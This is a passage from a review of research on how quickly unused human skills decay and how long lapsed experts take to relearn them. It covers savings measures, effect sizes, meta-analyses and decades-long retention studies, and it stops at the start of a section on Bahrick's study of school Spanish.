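# How fast unused skills fade and what it costs to retrain lapsed experts

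## What skill decay is and how it is measured

Skill decay is the loss of performance on a learned skill after a period without use. Someone who passed a first-aid course two years ago and has not practiced since will usually do worse at chest compressions than on the day of the course. Psychologists have measured forgetting since 1879 and the decay of practical skills since the early 1900s. Armed forces and hospitals have taken a particular interest because they need people to perform rare tasks well. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of military reservists, who may train formally only once or twice a year, yet whose commanders expect them to need little refresher training when called up. Automation can create the same gap in practice, because people stop practicing a task when software takes it over. Anyone who wants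 them to take the task back needs to know how much skill they have lost and how long retraining would take.

The retention interval is the time between the last practice of a skill and the next test of it. Relearning, which some researchers call reacquisition, is the practice that brings a person back to an earlier standard. A lapsed expert is someone who was once fully competent at a task but has stopped performing it. Automation often leads to partial disuse, in which people stay in the job while a machine performs part of the task. Requalification is the formal training and testing that restore a lapsed person's permission to work. Regulators set its length, so it may be longer or shorter than the relearning a given person needs.

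### Three kinds of skill

A procedural skill is the ability to carry out a task with several steps, such as assembling a bookcase. A perceptual-motor skill is the ability to guide movement by sight or feel, as in riding a bicycle. A cognitive skill is the ability to recall, judge, diagnose or plan, as when someone works out why a car will not start. Most jobs mix all three. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, gives the example of a novice chef who has memorized every step of a difficult recipe but still cannot cook it precisely under time pressure.

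Researchers do not agree on how to label types of skill. Tatel counts as procedural any learned action with a non-verbal motor component, which includes balancing on a board but not reciting assembly steps aloud. A published figure for "procedural skills" may therefore cover much of what other researchers would classify as perceptual-motor skill.

Different kinds of skill fade at different speeds. *The Doing*, Gawron's 2019 review of skill retention research, describes an experiment by Sitterley and Berge (1972) on flying a simulated spacecraft from launch to orbit. Continuous control of the vehicle declined only moderately in the first three months without practice, while performance on procedures had declined strongly after one month. People can also rehearse cognitive skills in their heads, which complicates measuring their decay. A physician who no longer sees patients but still thinks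 through case reports is getting some practice. Arthur and colleagues treated mental rehearsal as practice and excluded studies that used it.

### Three things that look like decay

A poor score after a gap does not prove decay, because the person may be trying less hard. Someone who expects a machine to catch mistakes may look less carefully, but would do as well as ever if the machine were off and the stakes were high. If reduced effort is the cause, performance should recover as soon as the person has a reason to concentrate, without the practice needed to reverse decay. Tatel points out that people also trade speed against accuracy, so someone who is slower at the retest may have chosen to be more careful.

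Knowledge can also go out of date without being forgotten. An accountant who returns after ten years may remember the old tax rules perfectly and still get the work wrong by applying them. A fair test of skill decay would mark that work against the old rules. The distinction affects the cost of retraining because the accountant has to learn the newer rules for the first time, which takes roughly as long as it would for any other experienced accountant.

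The third possibility is that the person never had the skill. Arthur and colleagues point out that people must acquire knowledge and skills before they can retain them. A trainee who has only ever worked with an automated system may fail without it, but has lost no skill and has no earlier standard to return to. Only a score from before the gap can distinguish this from decay. Without one, even careful comparisons mislead. For example, more able people appear to retain more, but Arthur and colleagues note that they may just have learned more in the same hours of training.

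### The drop in score and the savings

The simplest measure of decay is the difference between a person's score at the end of training and the score at the first test after the retention interval. In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory*, introduced another. He looked at how much less time people need to learn something again than they needed to learn it originally. Savings is the share of the original learning time that relearning does not need:

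savings = (original learning time − relearning time) / original learning time

Suppose a woman takes 40 hours to learn to operate a machine and, some years after she last used it, 8 hours to relearn it to the same standard. Her savings are (40 − 8) / 40, or 80%. Savings would be zero if relearning took the full 40 hours and 100% if she needed no relearning.

Ebbinghaus was his own only subject. In 1879 and 1880 he ran 163 tests, most of them on eight lists of 13 nonsense syllables, learning each list until he could recite it twice without error and relearning it after an interval of between 20 minutes and 31 days. Savings fell to 58% after about 20 minutes and to roughly half after an hour. After a day they stood at 34%, after six days at about a quarter, and after a month at a fifth. He fitted the results with an equation, in which t is the time in minutes and the logarithm is to base 10:

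savings (%) = 184 / ((log t)^1.25 + 1.84)

The curve drops steeply and then flattens. Ebbinghaus's equation gives 21% at 31 days and 17% when extended to a full year, an interval he did not test. He regarded the equation only as a summary of his own data. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment with a 22-year-old Dutch subject, who spent about 70 hours on the lists, and obtained a similar curve. Nonsense syllables are about the most forgettable material there is, so the shape of the curve is more useful here than its percentages.

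A person can fail the first test badly and still have high savings. Suppose the machine operator left training with a score of 90, against a pass mark of 80, and scores 45 on her first attempt after the gap. By that measure she has lost half her performance and is unfit to work, but after eight hours of retraining she is back at 90. A manager who needs the machine running this afternoon should use the test score of 45, but if there is a week to prepare, her savings of 80% are the better guide.

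*Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of two of its co-authors decades after their original learning. In 1954 the psychologist Richard Atkinson had memorised fixed sequences of adjectives to run his dissertation experiments. After 67 years he studied lists in which half the words kept their old order and half were scrambled. Over 15 cycles through the lists, he correctly anticipated an average of 2.9 words in the old order and 1.6 in the scrambled order, although he did not know that the words came from his dissertation. With one man and two lists this could be chance, and Maxcey and colleagues call the result only suggestive. The other co-author, Denis Cousineau, was tested on a skill, finding unfamiliar shapes in a display, which he had practised for 74 one-hour sessions. When he tried again 22 years later, his response times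 started at about the level of his twelfth original session and rapidly approached his old best.

Savings has weaknesses too. Because it is a proportion, it does not show how much retraining is needed. Savings of 80% leave 8 hours of retraining if the original training took 40 hours, and 800 hours if it took 4,000. Gawron describes a study of instrument flying by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1960) in which one group had ten training trials (attempts at the task) and another had five. After 120 days, the ten-trial group still flew better but needed more trials to regain its own earlier standard, which was presumably higher. It did not need more as a share of its original training.

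The other difficulty is the shape of the learning curve. Murre and Chessa (2023), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, prove that savings equal the fraction of a memory's strength that survives, however well the person learned at first, provided that strength grows at a steady rate with practice. If L hours of practice build a certain strength and a fraction f of it survives the gap, relearning the missing 1 − f takes L(1 − f) hours, so savings equal f. The assumption of steady growth fits Ebbinghaus's syllables very well, but it probably does not fit most jobs, where the early gains come quickly and the last ones slowly. If the first half of a skill takes 10 hours to learn and the second half takes 30, a person who has slipped back to the halfway point, and who relearns no faster than before, needs 30 of the original 40 hours. Savings are then 25%, although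 half the skill remains.

### Effect size

Studies score performance in different units, such as seconds, errors, points or percentages. To compare them, researchers convert the drop into an effect size (d), the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose a class averages 80 points at the end of training, with a standard deviation of 10, and 72 points six months later, with about the same spread. Then d = (72 − 80) / 10 = −0.8, where the minus sign marks a loss. By the usual convention, which Arthur and colleagues follow, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the class now performs like someone who stood at about the 21st percentile when training ended.

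An effect size measures the drop in standard deviations, not as a percentage of skill lost. The same eight-point drop would give a d of −2 in a class with a standard deviation of 4, because its members started out more alike. An effect size also doesn't show whether people are still good enough to work. With a pass mark of 70, the average member of this class would still pass. Most pooled estimates of decay are effect sizes, including Tatel's figure of about 0.08 a month for accuracy, so they need to be converted into test scores before anyone can use them to plan retraining.

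### Why only the first attempt counts

Many researchers retest people over several trials and report the average. This makes retention look better than it is, because people relearn during the test. If someone finished training with a score of 90 and then scored 50, 70, 80, 85 and 90 on five retest trials, the first trial would show a loss of 40 points, but the average of 75 would show a loss of only 15.

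In an experiment by Melton (1964) that Gawron summarizes, 336 students tracked a moving target after gaps of up to a week, and those who had lost ground recovered it by the second or third trial. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) describes a study in which 150 people learned two air traffic control tasks and two search tasks and returned after a month. Different ways of measuring and analyzing the same performances produced biased estimates of how much the participants had lost, especially when relearning was involved. Tatel concludes that only the first trial measures retention, and that published averages have probably led researchers to underestimate decay.

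The first trial has a smaller bias in the opposite direction. It slightly overstates long-term forgetting because people need a moment to settle into a task. Gawron cites a study by Catalano (1978) in which tracking error rose after a one-minute rest, and Catalano attributed the rise to a lack of warm-up. This bias hardly matters for a skill such as restarting a heart, because the patient depends on the first attempt whether or not the rescuer has warmed up.

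### Why people forget, and why overlearning helps

Theories of forgetting fall into three main groups. In trace decay theories, the memory itself weakens without use. Interference theories attribute forgetting to other learning. For example, someone who has spent five years driving on the left reaches for the wrong side of the car after returning home. According to *Survival of the Fittest*, a 2019 paper on memory, interference is greatest when the competing material is very similar. The third group attributes forgetting to the loss of retrieval cues, the sights and circumstances that bring a memory back. People remember best when they are tested in conditions that match those in which they learned, so a retired nurse may be unable to describe a procedure but still perform most of it with the equipment in hand.

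The explanations overlap. In many interference theories, for example, the memory stays intact but can't be retrieved because other memories share its cue. Longer disuse predicts greater loss under all the explanations, so a curve of scores over time cannot show which is right. Arthur and colleagues also caution that the length of disuse may affect skill through something other than time itself.

Researchers disagree about whether forgotten material is damaged or only out of reach. *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting* (Xu, Prat and colleagues, 2025) estimated how fast each of 33 people forgot Swahili vocabulary and compared this with earlier scans of their brains at rest. Connections within a network thought to maintain memories, and between that network and sensory areas, predicted a person's speed of forgetting with a correlation of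 0.77. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that stored memories degrade, while Maxcey and colleagues suggest that undisturbed records may last for decades. Neither study settles this for working skills, since the first used a small sample learning word pairs and the second studied two individuals. High savings show that something survived under either theory, but the answer would still matter for retraining. If the records survive, a short spell with the old tools might restore a great deal, and if they have degraded, the trainee has to rebuild them.

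Overlearning, which is practice continued after a person first reaches the required standard, slows skill decay. A trainee who needs ten trials to perform a task without error and then does five more has done 50% overlearning. According to Arthur and colleagues, the extra repetitions may help by strengthening the link between a situation and the right response, providing more feedback, and making performance more automatic, so that it takes less concentration. They may also build confidence, which reduces anxiety at the test. In an experiment by Melnick (1971), which Gawron reviews, 80 students learned to balance on an unstable platform. Four weeks later, those who had done 200% overlearning retained the skill better than those who had done none.

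How long the benefit of overlearning lasts is less certain. Gawron also describes a tracking experiment by Ammons and colleagues (1958) in which eight hours of practice gave better results than one hour, but the advantage had gone after two years. Tatel suspects that skills are protected once they become almost automatic, and notes that most people do not reach that stage during training. Experts often reach it on the job. Someone who has done the same task every working day for ten years has overlearned it far beyond anything in these experiments, so decay rates from students who had only just reached the standard probably overstate what such a person would lose. Parts of the job that rarely came up, such as emergency procedures, would not have this protection.

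## What the pooled studies show: three meta-analyses from 1998 to 2025

Most experiments on skill decay are small and cover one task and one or two retention intervals. A meta-analysis combines many experiments by converting each result into an effect size and averaging them, with more weight for larger samples. Three meta-analyses have covered skill decay in general. All three show that people lose a good deal of skill within a year, but their results differ on how steadily the loss builds up and which skills are most at risk.

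### Loss by length of disuse

For the 1998 analysis, Arthur and colleagues collected 189 data points from 53 articles, dropped 11 extreme results and grouped the other 178 by how long people had gone without practice. They reported that the loss grew from d = −0.01 within a day of training to d = −1.4 after more than a year. A drop of 1.4 standard deviations would leave the average person scoring lower than about 92% of the group did when training ended. Arthur and colleagues describe this as performing at less than 92% of the earlier level, which confuses a rank with a percentage of performance.

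The detailed results are much less orderly than the summary. The table shows them next to Tatel's rerun of the analysis, which applied the same method to studies published up to 1998 but included only skills with a motor component.

| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills: d (data points) | Tatel's rerun, accuracy of motor skills: d (data points) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | +0.02 (3) | none |
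| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| Over 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

The 1998 column shows a large drop after the first day and no trend from then on. People who had gone one to two weeks without practice had lost more than people who had gone over a year. Arthur and colleagues report a correlation of −0.51 between the length of the gap and the change in score across the eight rows, but without the first row it falls to −0.07.

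The most likely reason is that the rows contain different tasks. Half the data came from the first week, and in some of those studies people memorized nonsense syllables, which they forget quickly. In Tatel's rerun, the first-week loss shrinks to −0.13 and the loss beyond a year grows to −2.51. Both figures in the last row are uncertain because only 2% of the original data points lay beyond one year.

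The second analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, is Wang's 2010 dissertation, which appeared as a book chapter in 2013. Wang included only training relevant to organizations and found 111 effects in 35 manuscripts. The average loss was −0.38. It was −0.08 within a day and between −0.24 and −0.84 for longer periods, with no clear linear relationship to the length of the gap. According to Tatel, the figure for 90 to 180 days was −0.71, and Wang had no data on longer gaps. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, count only three of Wang's 111 data points beyond 90 days, so even that figure has little support. Only eight articles appear in both the 1998 analysis and Wang's, so the two are nearly separate bodies of evidence, and neither shows loss increasing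 steadily as the gap lengthens.

### From scattered results to a monthly rate

The third analysis is much larger. Tatel and a team of assistants screened 20,379 sources for his dissertation and kept 457, all on skills with a motor component. He published the results with his adviser, Phillip Ackerman, as *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025). Instead of sorting studies into bins, they used metaregression, which treats each result as a point on a graph, with months without practice along the bottom and d up the side, and fits a line through the points:

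d = a + b × months

The slope b is the loss added by each month. The intercept a is the loss the line implies at month zero.

Each point's weight depends on how precisely the study measured its effect. With N₁ people tested before the gap and N₂ after it, the variance due to chance is

v = (N₁ + N₂) / (N₁ × N₂) + d² / (2(N₁ + N₂))

A study that tests 30 people on both occasions and finds d = −0.5 has a sampling variance (v) of 0.069. With 300 people, v would be 0.007. The model adds a second variance for real differences between studies, such as differences in task, and weights each study by one divided by the sum. Tatel estimates this second variance at 0.42 for accuracy. Because that is much larger than either v, the study with ten times as many people gets only about 15% more weight.

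Tatel fitted separate lines for measures of accuracy, of speed, and of both mixed together:

| | Accuracy | Speed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.25 | −0.14 | −0.58 |
| Change per month | −0.08 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Predicted d after 6 months | −0.72 | −0.52 | −0.96 |
| Predicted d after 12 months | −1.18 | −0.90 | −1.33 |
| Predicted d after 24 months | −2.12 | −1.66 | −2.07 |

On these lines, someone who was average at the end of training would fall to about the 16th percentile of the newly trained in accuracy after 9 to 12 months. That is an average over very different tasks. The variance of 0.42 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.65, so after six months about two-thirds of tasks should have a true loss between −0.1 and −1.4. The length of the gap explains only 14% of the differences between studies for accuracy and 5% for speed, so a manager can infer little about how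 much skill an employee has lost from time away alone.

To express the losses as a share of what people had learned, Tatel also pooled the gains from training. Trainees improved by an average of 1.49 standard deviations in accuracy, 1.89 in speed and 2.47 on mixed measures. According to the published article, they had lost half of these gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 for speed and 11 for mixed measures. The dissertation gives ranges instead (6 to 9, 12 to 15 and 9 to 12 months) and estimates that all the gains were gone after about 15, 27 and 30 months. The article includes 1,344 effect sizes and the dissertation 1,352, but the monthly rates of loss are the same.

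The half-loss figures depend heavily on how much people had gained. Tatel warns that the mixed measures came mostly from medical and dental tasks, where beginners may have started from a lower level. Experts have gained more than any of these trainees, so they would take longer to lose half their gain even if they lost skill just as fast. By the same line, someone who had gained 3 standard deviations in accuracy would reach the halfway point after nearly 16 months instead of 6.5.

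### Which skills fade faster

Arthur and colleagues found that skill declined more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones (−1.15 against −0.75). Wang similarly found that skill faded most on tasks with moderate mental demands and little physical activity, and least on strongly physical tasks with few mental demands. Tatel could not test this because he left out tasks without a motor component. His rate of 0.08 a month therefore applies to skilled movement and may be too low for diagnosis or planning. The 1998 comparison suggests that losses are about 50% larger for cognitive tasks, but it pools all retention intervals, so some of the difference may come from the length of the gaps.

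The analyses contradict each other on whether people retain continuous tasks, such as tracking a target, better than fixed sequences, such as a preflight check. Earlier reviewers were confident that they do. Arthur and colleagues found the reverse, with losses of −1.04 for continuous tasks and −0.71 for fixed sequences, but their data included 85 cognitive data points for continuous tasks and only 24 for fixed sequences. Wang, with a different mix, found that people retained continuous tasks better. Tatel found a difference only on mixed measures, and he suspects that the distinction suits laboratory tasks better than jobs. A surgeon, for example, follows fixed steps and makes continuous adjustments in the same operation.

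It is also less clear than it once seemed that speed outlasts accuracy. In the 1998 meta-analysis, accuracy fell about three times as much as speed (−1.00 against −0.32), but Tatel's monthly rates of loss for the two, 0.08 and 0.06, do not differ significantly. People can trade speed and accuracy against each other, so either measure is hard to interpret alone. Among studies that reported both, the correlation between the two losses was only 0.16.

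Tatel's most useful finding for anyone planning retraining is that people lost accuracy more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory tasks, by 0.11 standard deviations a month. The overall rate of 0.08 mixes the two kinds of task, so the rate for real work is presumably lower. Arthur and colleagues had found almost no difference (−0.93 for natural tasks, −0.98 for artificial ones), but they compared average losses, whereas Tatel compared how fast the losses grew.

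Skill at complex tasks also tended to fade less. Wang found less decay on tasks with many distinct steps than on tasks with few (−0.26 against −0.50, in Tatel's summary), and less on tasks with changing conditions than on stable ones. The exception was the need to coordinate and sequence actions, which went with greater loss. Tatel rated tasks on a three-point scale and found that each extra point for number of steps reduced the monthly loss by 0.03 for accuracy and 0.06 for mixed measures. Perhaps complex tasks demand more effort, so people learn them more thoroughly. But the real-world tasks were also more complex, and Tatel could not separate the two influences. Tests of complex tasks also tend to last longer, which gives people time to relearn during the test.

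When people had some chance to use the skill during the gap, their monthly loss in accuracy was smaller by 0.06, which is most of the average rate. The estimate was the same for mixed measures but statistically uncertain, and there was little sign of a benefit for speed. Tatel counted even one earlier retention test as practice, as well as access to a simulator that people may never have used. If so little practice removes most of the loss, people who still do the task now and then should keep far more of their skill than people who have stopped. However, only about a tenth of the accuracy results involved such practice, and in most of these studies participants were not assigned to practice or to refrain.

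The three analyses provide almost no evidence on overlearning, which reviewers in the 1980s considered the most important influence on retention. In the 1998 analysis, only 30 of the 178 data points included information on it, the range was narrow, and the apparent effect was tiny. Wang had too little data to test it. Tatel did not test it because few trainees practice until a skill is almost automatic, so he expected overlearning to explain little of the variation in retention except on fairly simple tasks. The main evidence that overlearning helps is a separate meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues (1992), which found a moderate benefit of 0.63 standard deviations. The lack of data seriously limits what the three analyses can show about lapsed experts, who differ from the people studied mainly in their years of daily repetition.

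The largest difference in the 1998 analysis was between tests held in the same conditions as the training (−0.94) and tests held in different conditions (−2.07), though the second figure is based on only four data points. The direction of the difference fits what psychologists know about memory cues, so it may help to retrain people on the equipment and in the setting where they will work.

### Relearning during the test

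Of Tatel's 1,352 effect sizes, 378 were positive, meaning people did better after the gap than before it. Most of these came from gaps of a week or less, when participants may still have been learning, but 122 came from longer ones. A month away from a task rarely improves performance. Tatel suspects that many participants relearned during the retest, traded speed for accuracy, or practiced without telling the researchers. If so, many of the negative results also understate the decline, and true decay is faster than 0.08 a month.

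In *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature*, He and Ackerman demonstrated the problem with an experiment using air traffic control and search tasks. They conclude that nobody can yet say definitively how much skill survives disuse, and they call for studies that separate decay from relearning.

A 2024 team experiment by Arthur and colleagues shows that even a little practice can distort a retest. The researchers trained 81 students, in 27 teams of three, on a computer simulation of an oil rig explosion. Players moved rig workers, helicopters and boats to close valves and rescue survivors, and could score up to 600 points in a ten-minute mission. Each student played some missions alone, controlling everything, and others in a team, controlling only one role. Training took five hours over two days. The students returned after 40 to 169 days, with an average of 73.

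| Average score | Before training | End of training | First test after the gap | End of relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 4 | 141 | 86 | 162 |
| Teams | 7 | 279 | 211 | 299 |

Individuals had lost 55 points, or 40% of their gains. The effect size was about −0.7, very close to what Tatel's line for mixed measures predicts at 73 days. By the end of one two-hour session that included three individual and three team missions, both individuals and teams were scoring higher than ever. Relearning therefore took at most two hours, at least 60% less than the original five.

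The order of the missions greatly affected team scores. Teams that went straight into a team mission on their return scored 93 points lower than at the end of training. Teams whose members each played one ten-minute mission alone first scored only 35 points lower, so testing only these teams would have shown little more than a third of the decay. Individual scores fell by about 54 points in either order, perhaps because a team mission lets each player practice only one of the three roles. Arthur and colleagues had not set out to study this, and they compared 17 teams with 10, so the result needs repeating. It suggests that a short solo session covering the whole task may restore a good part of a team's performance during retraining.

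The experiment also gives a reason to distrust the pooled monthly rate. Students had lost 0.6 points more for each extra day they were away. That is 18 points a month, or nearly a quarter of a standard deviation for individuals, three or four times the rate in the metaregressions. The gaps were not randomly assigned, so students who came back late may have differed in other ways. Still, a pooled rate can easily be lower than the rate of decay on any one task, because researchers tend to choose different tasks for long studies than for short ones.

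In Tatel's data, unpublished studies showed larger average losses in accuracy than published ones (−0.53 against −0.35), possibly because researchers who evaluate training prefer to publish results that show good retention. But losses in the unpublished studies grew by 0.09 a month less than in the published ones. Since the overall rate is only 0.08, this would leave almost no growth with time. Tatel judges that publication bias has not changed his results much, which seems reasonable for the existence of decay but less so for its monthly rate.

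### Carrying the rate out to five and ten years

A function that a machine has performed for years raises the question of what happens after much longer gaps. With the rounded monthly rates, the straight lines give these answers:

| Predicted d | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −5.05 | −9.85 |
| Speed | −3.74 | −7.34 |

These figures can't be right. Training had improved accuracy by only 1.49 standard deviations, so after five years people would be about 3.6 standard deviations worse than before their first lesson, and after ten years more than 8 worse. Forgetting can return people to their starting level, but it shouldn't take them below it. The decline must therefore slow at some point, and for accuracy it must do so before about 16 months.

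Tatel's main analysis includes few long retention intervals. Of the 493 intervals, 44% were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year. He excluded two results from 5 and 10 years because such long intervals would have skewed the slope, so the longest remaining interval was two years. Nearly all the studies measured people at the end of a course and again some time later, so they describe newly trained people, not experts.

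Tatel nevertheless concludes that motor skills decline in a straight line. He rejected curves because they fitted no better for speed and mixed measures, and for accuracy, where they did fit better, they implied that skill would eventually rise again without practice. With so few long intervals, this is weak evidence against a curve that flattens. The intercepts are some evidence for such a curve. The line for accuracy starts at −0.25 at month zero, when there should be no loss, which suggests that people lose skill faster in the first days than in the months that follow. Arthur and colleagues had also hoped to fit a flattening curve in 1998, but gave up because their data were too lopsided for the statistics.

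The choice of curve matters a great deal. Tatel's line for accuracy implies that people keep about 78% of their training gains after one month and 52% after six, a range in which he has plenty of data. Three simple curves pass through exactly those two points, with t in months:

- straight line: share kept = 83.2 − 5.2t
- exponential: share kept = 84.6 × e^(−0.081t)
- power law: share kept = 78 × t^(−0.226)

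Under the straight-line model, people lose the same amount of skill every month. Under the exponential model, they lose the same fraction of their remaining skill each month, here about 8%. Under the power law, that monthly fraction shrinks over time, so people lose the same share of their remaining skill between 6 and 12 months as between 5 and 10 years.

| Share of training gains kept | Straight line | Exponential | Power law |
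|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 6 months | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 1 year | 21% | 32% | 44% |
| 2 years | −42% | 12% | 38% |
| 5 years | −229% | under 1% | 31% |
| 10 years | −541% | 0% | 26% |

The exponential and power-law estimates differ by a factor of two after one year. After five years, people have lost all their gains under the exponential curve but keep nearly a third under the power law. Measuring skill loss more precisely in the first six months would not settle which curve is right.

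Pooled data may show a long tail even if each separate skill decays exponentially. Suppose a job consists of two skills, one that halves every 3 months and one that halves every 24. After 3 months the worker has 50% of the first and 92% of the second, an average of 71%. After two years the average is 25%, almost all of it from the durable skill, compared with 6% if it had kept falling at the pace of the first 3 months. Real jobs combine many skills with different rates, so the decline should slow as the fragile ones disappear. How much is left after five or ten years then depends mainly on the most durable skills, and measuring those requires testing people who have been away that long.

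## Skills retested after decades: typing, juggling, school Spanish and algebra

Very few researchers have tested people after gaps long enough to show how forgetting continues over decades. Some of the earliest were psychologists who taught themselves a skill, left it alone for years and then timed how long it took to relearn. Later researchers tested people who had learned Spanish or algebra at school up to half a century before. In general, people did worse after such gaps but still did better than beginners.

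### Typists and jugglers

In the early 1900s the psychologist E. J. Swift ran a 50-day experiment on learning to type. *Literaturbericht*, a German review from the time, describes the routine as copying as many words as possible for an hour each day and recording the count. According to Tatel, Swift trained himself, did not type for two years and 35 days, and then retrained over 11 days. Assuming that he again practiced for an hour a day and regained his old speed, he needed 78% less practice the second time. The share of his speed that he still had after the break could be higher than 78%, because early gains come quickly, or lower, because people usually relearn faster than they first learn.

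Hill typed daily for five months in an experiment published in 1913, then tested himself after 25 years without practice and again at 50 years, when he was over 80. Tatel reports the same general pattern for all these early experiments: people usually fell short of their old level at first, but needed less time to regain it than they had needed to learn. He gives no relearning time for Hill, so the result supports the claim that relearning is faster even after decades, but doesn't show how much faster. Because Hill had practiced again at the 25-year test, the second test followed only about 25 years without typing, and by then his age could have slowed him as much as the disuse.

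Retests also interrupted the period of disuse in the juggling experiment. Swift had two people practice for 42 days at keeping two balls going, with one always in the air. He retested both monthly for five months and again after 18 months, and one of them after six years. By then, that person had juggled on at least six occasions since training ended. Tatel's own rule counts even one earlier retest as practice, so the six-year result reflects very rare use rather than six years of disuse.

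Ammons (1988), in *Long-term retention of a simple motor skill*, tested more people and included comparison groups. He traced 13 men who had taken part in an experiment as students 14 to 18 years earlier. The task was to hold the tip of a stylus on a small brass target while a turntable carried it round once a second. Both times, the men practiced for three eight-minute periods with five-minute rests between them. Two other groups of 13 men did the same two sessions only a week apart. One group matched the returning men's age when they first learned, and the other matched their age at the retest, so Ammons could check whether aging explained the results.

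For the first eight minutes, the men returning after 15 years performed much like novices. After a five-minute rest, their performance jumped to the level of the men who had been away for a week, although it fell off faster toward the end of a practice period. If testing had stopped at eight minutes, they would have appeared to have lost nearly all their skill. Ammons concludes that they had kept what they learned and lost only "reminiscence", the gain in performance that appears after a rest from practice, and that this came back with the first rest.

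The evidence for this explanation is weak because it comes from 13 volunteers who had practiced a task for only 24 minutes. Ammons also found them through the local telephone directory, so he missed anyone who had left town.

### Steering after two years away

*Degradation of Learned Skills* (Gardlin and Sitterley, 1972), a review that Boeing prepared for NASA, describes a more demanding experiment by Fleishman and Parker (1962). Trainees used an aircraft-style stick and rudder pedals to keep a moving dot at the center of a screen and a needle at zero. They practiced for about six hours in total, in 17 sessions of 21 one-minute trials spread over six weeks. Some trainees worked the task out largely for themselves. The rest received an explanation and a demonstration, help during the first three sessions, and critiques later on.

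The coached trainees returned after 1, 5, 9 or 14 months and had lost virtually nothing. The self-taught trainees showed no loss after 9 or 14 months, but those who returned after 24 months began with nearly twice as much error as the others. This difference disappeared by the end of the first minute, and within two or three minutes they were back at their old level. Three minutes of relearning after 357 minutes of training gives savings of 99%.

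One minute of doubled error would raise the average for a 21-minute session by only 5%, so the loss is easy to miss. Gardlin and Sitterley's overview cites this experiment as showing no noticeable decline after two years, although their detailed summary reports the doubling.

The coached trainees did better on their return than the self-taught ones, but they had also been better when training ended. When Fleishman and Parker compared people who had finished at the same level, the difference was no longer significant. Coaching apparently helped people retain the skill only by helping them learn it better. People who scored higher at the end of training also tended to score higher late in the first retraining session, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.98 depending on the group. Those later scores came after several minutes of practice, so they reflect how well people recovered rather than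 how well they performed on the first attempt.

Trainees who reach a high standard may not all keep it equally well. Those who finish training with high scores may have more natural ability, which could also help them retain the skill. In a balancing experiment by Carron (1971) that Gawron summarizes, everyone did worse after two years, but people with better balance kept more of their skill.

Fleishman and Parker also compared two retraining schedules. Half the trainees did four sessions in a row with ten-minute breaks, and the others did one session a day for four days. The daily group was better at the end of retraining, but a week later there was no difference. Both groups then scored better than they ever had in the original training, though only the daily group's gain was statistically significant. For this task, an employer could have fit the retraining into an afternoon without lasting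 harm.

Gardlin and Sitterley's fuller summary of the 1958 tracking experiment by Ammons and colleagues contradicts Gawron's statement that the advantage of extra training had disappeared after two years. Students used a stick and pedals to keep a model airplane level. By the end of training, those who had trained for one hour were on target about 70% of the time, and those who had trained for eight hours about 90%. The eight-hour group stayed ahead at every interval, although both groups lost about the same amount. Its lead shrank from 20 percentage points at the end of training to about ten on the first retraining trial. Both groups regained as much as three-quarters of the loss within five minutes.

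Some steering skills are harder to regain. Hammerton (1963) had 18 of his colleagues use a thumb joystick to move a spot of light onto a line. The joystick controlled the spot's acceleration rather than its position, which makes the task much harder. With practice they cut their time from 46 seconds to about 10. Six months later, those who had stopped training at that point needed about 40 seconds, so they had lost more than 80% of their improvement. Colleagues who had continued training until their scores were more stable needed about 19 seconds. Relearning took half as long as the original training.

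| Skill | Original practice | Time away | First attempts on return | Practice needed to recover | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift's typing, in Tatel | 50 days | 2 years, 35 days | probably below old speed | 11 days | 78% |
| Following a turntable, in Ammons | 24 minutes | 15.5 years on average | like novices | 8 minutes, then a rest | about 67% |
| Fleishman and Parker's self-taught group, in Gardlin and Sitterley | 6 hours | 2 years | nearly double the error | 2 to 3 minutes | 99% |
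| Hammerton's joystick task, in Gardlin and Sitterley | until scores leveled off | 6 months | 40 seconds instead of 10, with standard training | half the original time | 50% |

The turntable figure is rough because it uses the level of the men who had been away for a week as the old standard. Even so, the lowest savings followed the shortest gap. Across these four tasks, difficulty and how thoroughly people had learned the skill seem to matter more than the number of years away. Time away also explained little in the pooled data.

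High savings, meaning fast relearning, may not always come from an old memory that survived. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) describes experiments in which motor memories lasting less than a minute led to faster relearning but did not predict what people retained 24 hours later. Longer-lasting memories did predict 24-hour retention, but went with slower relearning. The researchers conclude that quick relearning and long-term retention depend on separate mechanisms. The experiments covered minutes and hours, so the finding may not extend to typists after 25 years. The source of the savings makes little difference to estimates of retraining time, which depend on how long people take to recover the skill.

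### Fifty years of school Spanish

Harry Bahrick, a psychologist at Ohio Wesleyan University, studied what happens to knowledge that people learn at school and then hardly use. For *Semantic memory content in permastore* (1984), he tested the reading comprehension, vocabulary and grammar of 733 people who had studied Spanish up to 50 years before. They also filled in a questionnaire on their Spanish courses, their grades, and how much Spanish they had read, written, spoken or heard since.

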